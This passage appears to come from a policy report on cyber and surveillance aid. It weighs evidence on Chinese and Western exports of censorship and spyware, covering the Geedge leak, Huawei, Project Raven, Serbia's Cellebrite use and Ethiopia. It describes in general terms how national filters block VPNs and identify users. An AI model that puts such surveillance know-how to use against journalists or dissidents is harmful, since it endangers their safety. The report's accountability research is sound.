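Some critics make the stronger claim that China is spreading its own system of political control. Gravett, writing in an African human rights law journal, describes a sustained effort by the Chinese government and companies to export the technology behind China's information controls. *China*, a report on the Indo-Pacific by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes a similar argument.

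Media researcher Iginio Gagliardone disputes this in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (2020). He argues that Chinese lending for telecoms mostly followed what African governments asked for, and that Chinese officials have avoided presenting their internet as a model for others. China's system grew through two decades of trial and error and depends on laws, bureaucracies and local companies, so another country could hardly copy it by buying equipment. LSE's *Don't blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) adds that blaming China lets African leaders and suppliers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Israel escape responsibility.

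Gagliardone distinguishes the Chinese government from Chinese companies. Huawei and ZTE advertise their safe city systems by citing how well such systems work in China. Results abroad have been less impressive. Huawei projected a 15 percent fall in violent crime in Islamabad, and crime fell in 2016, but by the end of 2018 it had risen by 33 percent.

Evidence from diplomacy mostly supports Gagliardone. In 2020, groups of African countries backed a Chinese proposal at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to study a new internet protocol that critics said would give states more control. In *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance*, Tugendhat and Voo (2021) found little relationship between that support and Chinese technology loans. Ethiopia, the largest borrower, didn't back the proposal. Tugendhat and Voo think domestic reasons are a more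 likely explanation for the support than Chinese persuasion.

Ethiopia is also Gagliardone's main example. It received almost half of China's lending for African communications between 2000 and 2016, yet in 2018 a new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, began to open up the press and the telecoms market. Later events weakened the example. War broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020, the month before Gagliardone's paper appeared, and the government cut off the region's communications. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) reports that, according to leaked documents, Geedge later supplied filtering technology to Ethiopia. But the reversal arguably supports Gagliardone's main point. The Ethiopian government had much the same Chinese-built network when it was loosening controls as when it was tightening them, so the decision to repress was its own.

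Gagliardone goes too far, though, in suggesting that Chinese loans haven't harmed civil liberties. Carter and Carter found that autocracies that received Huawei equipment filtered and shut down the internet considerably more than the forecasts predicted, so governments' own aims don't explain everything. But democracies that received the equipment mostly didn't change in the same way on filtering and shutdowns, which suggests that it doesn't spread China's system wherever it goes.

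I think the evidence fits the cost argument best. A ruler who already wants to censor can do more of it with better equipment, whether or not the supplier cares about the ruler's politics. Beraja and colleagues' result for unrest also fits, since it suggests that governments buy such equipment when they feel threatened. A Western supplier with no interest in exporting authoritarianism could therefore cause the same harm by selling the same capability to the same ruler.

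### Missing deals and old data

Both studies miss many sales. By 2019, Huawei had installed safe city systems in more than 100 countries, but Carter and Carter's records show projects in only 64. Tugendhat and Voo count just over $3.5 billion in Chinese telecoms loans to Ethiopia, about $800 million of which went to Huawei projects, while Carter and Carter's records list no more than $391 million for any country. Those records probably cover mainly money that Huawei itself provided, such as a $300 million credit to an Indonesian telecoms company, and leave out many state bank loans that paid for Huawei's work.

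Carter and Carter argue that such gaps make their estimates too low, because some countries in the comparison group actually have Huawei equipment. That is right if the missing deals are random, but it could be wrong if secret deals are more likely to become public when journalists investigate a government for spying, since the known recipients would then be unusually repressive.

The studies also lack information on what most projects contained. A training course for students and a police camera network count equally if they cost the same. This is a serious gap for cyber aid, because a transfer of only firewalls for a finance ministry would look the same in the data as one that included a national internet filter.

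Beraja and colleagues depend heavily on press releases and news reports, which miss deals that both sides want to hide. They show that American and Chinese companies have announced sales to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, so companies don't hide every sale to an autocracy. They also checked their results by dropping the United States from the comparison between China and other suppliers, and the results were similar. But they know the value of only about 5 percent of the deals, so a sale of a few cameras usually counts the same as the sale of a nationwide system.

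The main analysis includes only the 100 largest economies, which is the more serious limitation for studying fragile states. This removes 148 deals and 44 buying countries. Chad and Burundi, both major recipients of Huawei projects, have economies too small to be included. Carter and Carter's study is therefore the better guide to very poor states, even though it covers less sensitive products.

The data are also getting old. Carter and Carter's Huawei records end in 2017 and Beraja and colleagues' deals end in 2021, before language models became widely available. Back then, some governments struggled to operate what they had bought, and Huawei's own staff reportedly helped security services in Uganda and Zambia spy on critics. Language models can now do some of the work that once required foreign engineers, so the estimates may be too low for equipment bought today. Neither study seems to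 have been independently replicated yet, although Carter and Carter have published their data.

### What the data show about Western suppliers

China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI, but it supplies only a minority of what autocracies and weak democracies buy. These countries averaged 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese companies, 0.8 with American ones, and 5.5, or nearly two-thirds, with companies from other countries. Germany was the second-largest exporter of smart city systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. If Chinese sales stopped, these governments could therefore still buy from many other suppliers, though perhaps not at the same price or with the same features.

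American companies' own restrictions seem to have had little effect on the overall pattern. Beginning in 2018, three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) announced bans on some sales to governments or police. American exports of surveillance AI were tilted toward mature democracies by 23 percentage points in deals up to 2017, but the tilt disappears when Beraja and colleagues include deals up to 2021. Later American sales must therefore have gone to autocracies and weak democracies more often than earlier ones did.

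The link with declining elections isn't specific to Chinese sellers either. Among autocracies and weak democracies, buying more surveillance AI during unrest was associated with a fall in election quality of 0.56 on the researchers' index when the seller was Chinese and 0.67 when it was American. The American estimate is less precise and just misses statistical significance, but it gives no reason to think American surveillance tools are safer in the hands of the same governments.

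Ethiopia has also obtained surveillance capabilities from several countries. Gagliardone recounts that the US National Security Agency began a program there in 2002 that helped the country's intelligence service intercept communications, originally to fight terrorism in neighboring countries. Ethiopia later bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team and from FinFisher, based first in Britain and then in Germany, and used Hacking Team's product against journalists and opposition leaders abroad. These sales would not appear in a study of Huawei. If they led experts to raise Ethiopia's repression scores after a Huawei project had begun, Carter and Carter's method would attribute the increase to Huawei.

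## What leaked files and network measurements show about national filtering systems

Carter and Carter knew roughly what each Huawei project cost but rarely what it contained. Leaked files show what a smaller Chinese company, Geedge Networks, supplied. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall (China's national internet filter), co-founded Geedge in 2018 and became its chief scientist. According to the files, the company worked for the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and for a fifth government that InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory, could not identify.

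### What leaked and how researchers checked it

InterSecLab obtained more than 100,000 internal documents. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, it and its partners spent about nine months indexing, translating and analyzing them. The partners included Amnesty International, the activist group Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project (which makes software for anonymous browsing) and several news organizations. They began publishing in early September 2025. On September 11, the hacktivist group Enlace Hacktivista released the whole collection, about 572 GiB. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues report in *Geedge Cases* that a store of software packages makes up four-fifths of that volume. The rest includes internal notes, a log of technical problems, and source code from MESA Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences that supplied many of Geedge's developers.

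The best evidence that the leaked files are genuine is the code. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built and ran a working copy of Geedge's main product. They found peculiarities in it, such as its own random number generators, that they also detected in the Great Firewall. A working firewall that behaves like the one already running in China would be harder to forge than a memo.

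Genuine code doesn't prove that every sale in the documents went ahead, so the partners looked for outside evidence. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) cites trade records of a Chinese state-owned company shipping servers to a Pakistani firm, and similar-looking servers appear in screenshots from Pakistan. Justice For Myanmar had reported on Geedge's work in Myanmar in June 2024, more than a year before the files became public. Its *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) also cites a draft contract from a second source. But Wu's list of the leaked files includes a 2023 draft contract for what looks like the same project, so the second source may not be independent of the leak.

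### How the system works

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which uses deep packet inspection. Justice For Myanmar describes how it fits into an internet provider's data center:

1. Traffic arrives on optical fiber. A bypass device copies it for inspection and protects the connection if the equipment fails.
2. Geedge's boxes analyze and filter the traffic, and log what they find.
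3. Switches send the logs to analysis servers, where staff can search them.
4. A separate private network connects the data centers to command centers, where government operators set rules for every provider.

The operator can find out who visited which website, and can read email that travels unencrypted.

Filtering websites is fairly simple, and Western companies have sold authoritarian governments the tools to do it for decades. Geedge mainly adds the ability to block the tools people use to get around filters, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). To block a VPN, engineers capture some of its traffic, extract a recognizable signature and load it into the gateway. A program called AppSketch identifies the domains and internet addresses a VPN app uses, and another, Cyber Narrator, searches for servers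 that keep changing address. Tong and Cai report that Geedge pools the addresses found in every client country, so a VPN server discovered in Ethiopia could soon be on a blocklist in Pakistan. Security companies share the addresses of ransomware servers in much the same way.

The operator identifies individual users by connecting internet records to mobile records. In Myanmar, the system can locate a subscriber's phone in real time by linking the subscriber's activity to a particular cell tower. In Pakistan, it can link a website visit to a phone and SIM card using the national identity database. It can also insert spyware into web pages that load without encryption.

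Geedge tested more intrusive functions in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have long targeted Uyghurs. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes a version of Cyber Narrator that maps a person's contacts and online groups. An alert system reports when a chosen person enters an area, changes SIM cards or makes an international call. Myanmar also bought Cyber Narrator, but Geedge's proposal for Myanmar describes it as a tool for finding VPN servers. Because Geedge sells a single package, Myanmar Internet Project assumes that every buyer gets every function, which is plausible but unproven.

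Geedge also explored using language models. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found records of researchers discussing how to combine location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of people they considered "harmful", and how to predict what those people would do next. In 2024 the researchers complained of a shortage of AI chips and turned to an older method, databases of known links between people and things. Benson and Goldstein attribute the delay to American chip controls, and the timing fits. They don't know how well the models worked, and they describe research rather than a product that foreign governments were already using. The records are two years old, and language models have improved a lot since.

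### A filter sold as network security

On its website, Geedge calls itself "a global provider of network security and intelligence equipment and solutions". Its proposed contract in Myanmar was for a "secure web gateway", which is also the ordinary commercial name for equipment that keeps malware out of an office. The security label isn't entirely false, since the rules for Geedge's system in the Chinese city of Quanzhou blocked fraudulent apps and gambling sites, and a project in Jiangsu province was meant to detect scams.

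In Myanmar, the National Cyber Security Center runs the national filter and also contains the national CERT. It reports to the transport and communications ministry, which the military seized in the 2021 coup. The statistics on military aid gave donors a reason to prefer civilian cyber agencies to interior ministries, but a donor following that rule in Myanmar could end up training this center's staff. The donor would also have to ask what else the agency operates and who gives it orders.

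### The four known deployments

| Country | Start | Setting or scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kazakhstan | Soon after Geedge's founding in 2018 | Its first foreign government client |
| Ethiopia | About 2021 | During the Tigray war, to detect and respond to unrest |
| Myanmar | Trial in 2022, VPN blocking from May 2024 | 26 data centers belonging to 13 providers |
| Pakistan | 2023 | At least four sites by December 2023 |

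The record is most detailed for Myanmar. Geedge technicians installed a trial system in June 2022, trained the center's engineers and demonstrated how to block 12 VPNs. The technicians later showed the engineers how to slow YouTube and control voice calls on the messaging app Viber. The ministry was drafting a contract by March 2023 and bought licenses in April 2024. In late May, people across the country found that their VPNs had stopped working. Geedge had also given the government a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging app Signal.

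According to press reports on the leaked files, the system in Myanmar monitored 81 million connections at once, or about 2.4 for each of the country's 33.4 million internet users. One phone can open many connections, so the figure is not a count of people monitored.

The government still needed the providers' cooperation. In April 2024, engineers at the mobile operator Mytel unplugged some links from the bypass device during network trouble, without telling anyone. This disrupted control of the traffic, and the center's staff came to Mytel's offices the next day to fix the problem. Mytel is partly owned by the military, so this was probably not resistance, but it shows that a provider's staff could physically disconnect the filter.

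Justice For Myanmar argues that Geedge may be aiding crimes against humanity, because the system could help the military find people whom it then tortures or kills. The danger is real, but Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that anyone had used the system to target activists. Justice For Myanmar also cites nearly 1,500 arrests for posts against the military, but that figure comes from a news report from February 2024, three months before the VPN blocking began, so the full system can't have caused those arrests.

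### Pakistan's reuse of Western equipment

Pakistan's telecoms regulator first sought bids for its Web Monitoring System in 2018, and the original version used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. When Sandvine pulled out in 2023 under US pressure, Geedge took over. Amnesty found that an early version of the new system reused Sandvine's equipment. It also kept fiber-optic tapping devices made by the American company Niagara Networks.

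A status report from December 8, 2023 places the new system at an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and a cable landing station. It mentions 650,000 entries for web addresses. The system can block 2 million active sessions at a time, according to OODA Loop's *Amnesty says Pakistan spying on millions through phone tapping firewall*.

Sandvine's exit from Pakistan suggests that a supplier's threat to leave can be weak. Pakistan found a replacement supplier that could use the old machines, so it lost much less than the value of the whole system. Lantern, which makes a tool for evading censorship, concludes that when Western companies leave under sanctions, Chinese companies replace them. This is only one case, and the filter may have worked worse during the changeover. But a supplier that wants its departure to matter should expect the hardware it sold to stay in use.

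Little of Pakistan's other monitoring system comes from China. The Lawful Intercept Management System lets the authorities listen to calls, read text messages and locate phones. Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates, sold it to Pakistan's telecoms companies with software from the German company Utimaco. The system can monitor more than 4 million people at once, about 2 percent of the population. Since 2024, intelligence officers above a certain rank have had access without a warrant. Amnesty found no court record of anyone ever obtaining the warrant the law requires. In theory, this system threatens Pakistani journalists at least as much as Geedge's does, because it can intercept their calls and messages.

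### How the companies responded

Geedge did not answer questions about Pakistan, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. Niagara said it follows US export rules.

Geedge used Sentinel, a licensing product from the French company Thales, to limit how long clients could run its software. Amnesty says that Geedge's machines won't operate without Sentinel. Thales replied that Geedge's software "does not rely on Sentinel to function" and that Sentinel has nothing to do with surveillance. Thales is right about surveillance in the sense that a license check doesn't inspect anyone's traffic. Its claim that the software doesn't rely on Sentinel is harder to reconcile with Amnesty's account, although Geedge could presumably write its own license check.

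Most telecoms companies in Myanmar did not respond to the allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Investcom, which owns the mobile operator ATOM, denied conducting "mass, unlawful surveillance" but refused to confirm or deny that third-party systems existed.

Another provider, Frontiir, denied having Geedge equipment on its premises. InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar consider this false. They have a diagram of the equipment in Frontiir's Yangon data center and a July 2024 document that records the completed installation at providers. The diagram alone could show a plan that nobody carried out, but the later document makes the denial hard to believe. British, Norwegian and Danish development funds have invested about $40 million in Frontiir since 2019, so Western public money helped finance a provider that, on this evidence, hosted the Chinese filter. The British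 and Danish funds said that they were discussing customer data security with the company and would consider the new information.

### Whether people in China could reach the data

InterSecLab concluded that Geedge employees in China managed clients' systems remotely and that the company shared data about the clients' internet users with students at MESA Lab. This would give foreigners access to a country's traffic records even if its government had good rules for handling them.

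Anyone who downloads the leak can check some of the evidence. Sheffey and colleagues found large lists of website names in MESA Lab's code repositories, with file names containing E21, Geedge's code for Ethiopia. The lists don't match any public ranking and seem to come from taps on a live network. Their file names suggest that they rank the top 1.2 million and 2 million sites, and one includes the date October 20, 2022. Such rankings show what Ethiopians were reading as a group but don't identify anyone. The lists therefore support the claim that client data reached MESA Lab, but they aren't enough by themselves to support the more serious claim that it included data on individuals.

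Benson and Goldstein, by contrast, say that the documents don't show Chinese backdoor access to data collected abroad. The two accounts may be compatible, because a client may know that its supplier logs in to fix faults and takes samples to improve the product, and access that the client knows about isn't a backdoor. Arrangements probably also differed by country. In Myanmar, the network linking the data centers to the command centers is probably cut off from the internet, and Geedge proposed to station technicians in the country. Tong and Cai found that clients set their own blocking rules through a simple interface while Geedge updated the underlying system from China.

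Geedge used its knowledge of clients' systems to improve their blocking. A supplier with remote access could instead use that access to stop abuse, as the provider of a hosted AI model could.

### What outside tests confirm

Researchers can test a national filter by trying to open websites from inside the country. For their 2026 paper, Sheffey and colleagues searched the leak for anything that looked like a website name and kept 6.9 million that led to a real address. They tried each one 25 times from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They also tried a standard list of the million most popular sites.

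| Country | Names from the leak blocked | Popular sites blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 218,339 (3.2%) | 7,821 (0.8%) |
| Pakistan | 113,796 (1.6%) | 19,406 (1.9%) |
| Myanmar | 3,131 (0.05%) | 1,713 (0.2%) |
| Algeria | 299 (0.004%) | 86 (0.009%) |

The tests confirm that Pakistan and Myanmar filter the internet, and they revealed almost 299,000 blocked names missing from the lists that researchers normally use. They are much weaker evidence of whose equipment does the filtering. If the leaked names reflected what Geedge's clients wanted to block, one might expect filters to block them more often than ordinary popular sites. China's filters did, about four times as often. Filters in Pakistan and Myanmar blocked the leaked names less often than popular sites, as did those in Algeria, which isn't a known client.

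A weak overall match between the leaked names and the names that countries block doesn't count against the files. The leak contains few actual blocklists because those belong to the customers, and Geedge or MESA Lab merely recorded many of the 6.9 million names or used them in research. A few files match better. Pakistan blocked 68 names from a list of servers for Psiphon, a tool for evading censorship, and Myanmar blocked 27 from a document titled as its VPN list. The paper doesn't say how many names each file contained, so these matches are only suggestive.

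Timing is a better check. Lantern cites measurements by OONI, a project that collects censorship tests from volunteers, showing that access to Psiphon in Myanmar was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025. This fits the files well, since the center bought its licenses in April 2024 and the blocking began in late May. The quirks Ablove and colleagues found in Geedge's code could be an even stronger test, because they can help identify the equipment itself.

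Sheffey and colleagues could not find suitable test points in Kazakhstan or Ethiopia, so their results can't confirm those deployments. Tests like theirs also can't detect monitoring in any country, because a monitored website loads normally. Outsiders therefore still depend on leaks, insiders and court cases to learn about monitoring, which is the most important risk in cyber defense aid.

### How typical these clients are

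The leak can't show how often governments that buy network security end up censoring with it, because it covers only one company, whose main business is filtering. A ministry that bought only patching and backups from another vendor would not appear in it. The files also don't include a full list of Geedge's customers. A job advertisement asked for staff willing to travel to Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India as well as Pakistan, but those trips could have been sales visits. The files contain little about prices or contract terms, so it is hard to judge whether a cheaper or better offer of real cyber defense could have competed.

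It is also unclear what these governments would have done without Geedge. On the day of the 2021 coup, Myanmar's providers cut off the internet on the military's orders, without using Geedge's system. The military also obtained customers' phone records from Telenor, the Norwegian company that then owned ATOM. Geedge probably added only effective VPN blocking and a single set of controls for all providers.

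Geedge's contribution probably mattered more in Myanmar than in Pakistan. Pakistan already had a national filter and had bought monitoring technology from several countries, so it could probably have found another supplier. Myanmar had fewer choices, because Britain, Norway and the European Union had barred their companies from selling it surveillance equipment. If Geedge had refused, the military might have had to rely longer on internet shutdowns, which also cut off businesses and banks.

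## Cases in which cyber aid was used against citizens

Geedge's clients used its filter for its intended purpose. Donors of cyber defense worry instead that a recipient will take help meant for catching criminals or terrorists and use it on journalists and opponents. Reporters and human rights groups have described this in the United Arab Emirates, Serbia, Uganda, Zambia and Ethiopia. None of these cases involved patching or backups, and all began before today's AI models. Although the UAE is a rich state, its case is useful because a US court file describes unusually clearly what its American supplier had permission to do.

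### United Arab Emirates

In 2009, the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help run its cyber programs while it built its own version of the US National Security Agency. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) recounts this history, drawing on a Reuters investigation.

Some CyberPoint employees defended Emirati government networks, while a separate team of more than a dozen former US intelligence staff, known as Project Raven, broke into computers and phones. The US government had licensed the hacking as well as the defensive work, so this was not a case of licensed defense slowly turning into hacking. The license let CyberPoint collect information "from communications systems inside and outside the UAE" but not target Americans. Project Raven was publicly described as defensive, and nine former members told Reuters that recruits learned its real purpose in a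 follow-up briefing.

Raven first targeted members of the Islamic State and later added foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. When the team began collecting Americans' messages, some members objected and helped write a policy for handling those messages, which their colleagues didn't always follow. Emirati activists lacked even this limited protection, because the license's ban on targeting covered only Americans.

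In late 2015, the UAE began moving the work to DarkMatter, a local company. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with three former Raven managers covers the next four years. DarkMatter didn't have the skills to hack, so it hired the managers at higher pay, and they continued the work in the same building with the same computers. CyberPoint had warned the managers in writing that they would need a new license, but they never got one. CyberPoint also told its remaining staff not to share licensed information with DarkMatter, but the managers obtained some anyway.

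In 2016, DarkMatter paid one American company about $750,000 and another more than $1.3 million for attack code and related tools. DarkMatter's staff built the code into two systems, KARMA and KARMA 2, that could break into a phone without its owner tapping anything. KARMA 2 succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts. Software updates from the phone's maker made KARMA much less effective in September 2016 and KARMA 2 much less effective in August 2017, but phones without the updates stayed vulnerable. Installing the updates may have protected some targets better than any term of the export license did.

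The managers' sworn statement mentions thousands of targets, including individuals, companies and governments, but doesn't identify any as activists. The claim that activists were targeted depends on what former employees told reporters.

Unhappy employees, campaign groups and journalists began exposing the project in 2017. In September 2021, the three men agreed to pay $1.685 million in total, give up their security clearances and accept limits on their future work. In return, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years. The charges were for exporting defense services without a license and for computer fraud, so the case did not depend on whether the targets were terrorists or reporters.

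Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, think prosecutors were lenient partly because the defendants could have argued that they thought the later, unlicensed work was as legal as the licensed work before it. At least one former member said that Raven was already targeting a human rights activist when CyberPoint ran it under the license. If Van Grack and Folio are right, weak supervision of the original license made it harder to punish people for working without one.

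### Serbia

Between 2017 and 2021, Norway funded a project worth at least $678,688 to help Serbia's interior ministry fight organized crime and meet the conditions for joining the European Union. The project included tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite that can unlock a phone and copy its contents. The United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS) bought and delivered them. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) bases this account on Norwegian government records.

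In August 2018, Norway's embassy stopped the delivery because it feared that sensitive data could fall into the wrong hands. According to UNOPS, the embassy was concerned about cybersecurity inside the ministry. The ministry then promised to cooperate on information security, and UNOPS delivered the tools in June 2019. That promise to protect data from outsiders did not limit how the ministry's own police used the data. The ministry also had UNOPS cancel the part of the grant that would have trained and licensed 30 forensic staff.

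Serbian police and the domestic intelligence agency, the BIA, later used Cellebrite's tools on journalists and activists. In February 2024, police brought in the journalist Slaviša Milanov after a traffic stop, and he left his phone, switched off, at the station's reception. The phone's records show the Cellebrite break-in at about 11:30. By 12:40, NoviSpy, Serbian-made spyware that can turn on a phone's microphone and camera, was running and trying to contact its server. Nobody had asked Milanov for his passcode or given a legal basis for a search. Both tools were also found on the phone of Nikola Ristić, a youth activist whom the BIA questioned that November.

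Other searches followed Serbian law. In December 2023, officers gave the environmental activist Ivan Bjelić a written order to unlock his phone, used Cellebrite's product to access all the data on the phone, and never charged him. Cellebrite says it licenses its tools for use with "a warrant or consent", so this search would probably have met its terms. A supplier that checks only for a warrant will miss abuses like this one in a country where the law gives the police too much discretion.

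The story came out because Milanov noticed that someone had switched off his phone's data and wi-fi, and asked Amnesty to examine the phone. Amnesty then tested the phones of about two dozen activists and journalists. It attributed NoviSpy to the BIA partly because one copy connected to internet addresses belonging to the agency. The BIA accused Amnesty of making "nonsensical statements", Dunya News reported. Traces on one activist's phone also led Google's researchers to a previously unknown flaw in Qualcomm chips that Cellebrite had been exploiting, and Qualcomm released a fix for millions of phones in October 2024.

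It is less clear how much of this Norway paid for. The forensic traces identify Cellebrite's product but not the particular machine, and by 2022 the ministry was seeking licenses under its own contract. Norway's stronger link to the abuse is that the donation was essential to setting up the ministry's system for analyzing phones, according to Norway's own project records.

Norway called the findings "alarming" and said that, if correct, they violated the agreed purpose of the aid. Its deputy foreign minister planned to meet the Serbian authorities and UNOPS, and expected UNOPS to investigate, according to The New Arab's *Serbia used Israeli firm's tech to spy on journalists, activists*. UNOPS said it had bought the equipment through open international competition and had monitored the project's effects. As a sign of success, it cited the renewed accreditation of Serbia's forensic laboratories,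 which it said had "human rights dimensions". But a laboratory can handle evidence properly even when the police bring it phones from people they should not be investigating. UNOPS didn't say whether it had assessed the risks to human rights.

Cellebrite said that its software doesn't install malware. That may be literally true, since the police could have installed NoviSpy by hand once the phone was unlocked. In February 2025, the company stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". heise online's *After Amnesty's accusations* noted that the company gave no details of its own investigation's findings.

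The suspension seems to have been narrow or short. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, citing Radio Free Europe, reports that the interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licenses through a Belgrade reseller in April 2025, extending its use of the tools until mid-2026. Cellebrite may have cut off only certain units, but a company that suspends a customer also needs control over its resellers. Amnesty's report had not stopped the police either. According to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025), Amnesty found traces of Cellebrite's tool on the phone of a student activist whom the authorities held on December 25, 2024, after the report had come out.

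### Uganda and Zambia

In 2018, Uganda signed a $126 million contract with Huawei for a safe city system, which the police said was for fighting crime. The British bank Standard Chartered lent $104 million toward the price. In Zambia, Huawei built a data center at the telecoms regulator as part of a plan to modernize government. China's Export-Import Bank financed most of the plan's first phase.

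Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported in a Wall Street Journal investigation that some of the Huawei technicians working inside the security services' offices in both countries helped to spy on the opposition. In December 2018, a Ugandan police team spent days trying to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition lawmaker. The team couldn't get its spyware to work, but officials said that Huawei's technicians got into the messages within two days. The messages named 11 lawmakers whom Wine planned to bring on stage at a concert, and the police arrested dozens of organizers and guests.

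In Zambia, officials said the targets were bloggers who had criticized President Edgar Lungu. In April 2019, Huawei staff reportedly got into the bloggers' Facebook pages, found their phone numbers and located the phones. The staff then stayed in contact with the police officers who went to arrest the bloggers.

The technicians' skills seem to have mattered more than Huawei's equipment. The spyware in both countries came from other companies, and the reporters found nothing special about Huawei's networks that made the spying possible. About half of the 40 people at the Zambian data center worked for Huawei, according to two officials there, and another said Zambians had "nowhere near the expertise". The reporters found no evidence that Huawei executives in China knew about the spying, or that anyone was spying for Beijing.

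The evidence is weaker than in Serbia because nobody published a forensic examination of the phones. The account comes from more than a dozen security officials, most of them unnamed, and is supported by screenshots of Wine's messages and by police documents that name the Huawei engineers.

Huawei denied the allegations, saying an internal investigation had cleared its staff and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. It also said it had never sold a safe city system in Zambia. A Ugandan spokesperson called the report "totally false" and a Zambian one called it "malicious", according to OODA Loop.

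Zambia's denial is hard to reconcile with its ruling party's earlier statements. In April 2019, the party announced on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down the bloggers. The party's spokesman also told the Journal that the regulator worked with Huawei against "fake news". Uganda's government had confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with its police and intelligence agencies, but wouldn't discuss interception. The reporters describe only one change in Huawei's behavior. Ugandan officials said that the company's representatives stopped attending technical briefings after the Journal sent it questions.

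### Ethiopia

Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency (INSA), which answers to the prime minister, is legally responsible for securing the country's information and networks in support of peace, democratization and development. Human Rights Watch's *They Know Everything We Do* (2014), based on more than 100 interviews, found that INSA also helped monitor the internet, filter websites and give the police and intelligence services access to private communications. Because spying was already part of its work, INSA didn't have to repurpose defensive tools as Serbia's police did.

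Some of the surveillance relied on ordinary business software. In 2009, Ethiopia's state telecoms monopoly installed a customer management system from the Chinese company ZTE, the kind phone companies use for billing. As set up there, it stored text messages and the details of every call, and could record conversations. Security officials could get all of this without a warrant.

In practice, they used it less than many Ethiopians feared. An employee who looked up calls estimated that he received no more than 30 requests a month. Human Rights Watch attributed this to a shortage of skilled staff and distrust between government departments. Officials more often took a suspect's phone and read through it. Human Rights Watch warned that surveillance might increase as the government became more skilled.

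Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab traced how Ethiopia used the spyware it had bought. In December 2013, someone used Hacking Team's spyware against journalists at ESAT, an Ethiopian television service run from abroad. Citizen Lab reported this attack in February 2014, and the same attacker returned that November and December with updated versions of the spyware. *Hacking Team Reloaded* (2015) suggested that the attacker "may be" INSA, and Citizen Lab researchers later named the agency without qualification.

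After hackers published Hacking Team's internal emails in 2015, Citizen Lab reported that the company had known about the attacks on journalists and had kept serving Ethiopia. Hacking Team said it had suspended Ethiopia's use of its spyware in late 2014 and ended the relationship in 2015. By the company's own account, though, the suspension only stopped Ethiopia from choosing new targets, and Ethiopia could still collect data from computers it had already infected.

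The spying soon resumed without Hacking Team. By May 2016, attackers were emailing Jawar Mohammed, who ran an Ethiopian opposition-leaning broadcaster from the United States, links to fake software updates containing spyware from the Israeli company Cyberbit. He received twelve such emails. *Champing at the Cyberbit* (Marczak, Alexander and colleagues, 2017) describes more than a year of monitoring a log that the attackers had left public on their server. The operators connected from Ethiopia, and the infected computers were in 20 countries. Some belonged to government agencies in Eritrea, then Ethiopia's enemy, so the spyware was used for both ordinary espionage and the pursuit of dissidents. The evidence points to Ethiopia but not to a particular agency.

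According to CyberScoop, Cyberbit told the researchers that it was addressing their concerns as far as its confidentiality obligations allowed and that it sold only to governments. Like INSA, Cyberbit combined defense with spying, selling commercial cybersecurity products as well as spyware. Citizen Lab's *Commercial Spyware* (2017) notes that Cyberbit's exposure was at least the fifth since 2013 to link Ethiopia's government to spyware attacks on its critics. The government later turned to Geedge for national filtering.

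### What recurs across the cases

The UAE and Ethiopia each had an agency with both a defensive and an intelligence mandate, and Zambia's telecoms regulator housed a squad that tracked critics. Such an agency can move people and tools between the two jobs without outside approval. Serbia's police and its intelligence agency, the BIA, were separate bodies, but phones in police custody still ended up with the BIA's spyware on them. Separating mandates therefore protects people only if the agencies don't share tools, premises or suspects.

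The agencies also assembled their surveillance from several suppliers. Serbia combined an Israeli unlocking tool with its own spyware, Uganda had Chinese technicians operating another country's product, and DarkMatter used American attack code. Each supplier could say, often accurately, that its product did only part of the surveillance. A donor who reviews one tool in isolation is likely to approve it, and should instead ask what the recipient already has that the tool would make more useful.

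Skilled people were scarce in every country except perhaps Serbia, so foreigners did much of the work. AI models could now do some of it instead, but a supplier could refuse to help with abuse only if it hosted the model itself.

None of these accounts describes a donor or supplier discovering the abuse through routine monitoring. It was exposed by a journalist who checked his phone settings, former employees, officials who talked about it, hackers who stole a company's emails, and attackers who left a log open. In the terms of the worked example on supplier threats, the chance of detection was low, and suppliers often did little even after the abuse became public. Targets can raise the chance of detection if they know where to take a suspicious phone, so it makes sense to fund forensic help for journalists alongside any aid for the police.

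### How selection bias limits the lessons

These cases are known because someone discovered and reported the abuse. A police laboratory that used Cellebrite only on drug traffickers would probably go unreported, so the cases can't show how often recipients abuse cyber aid.

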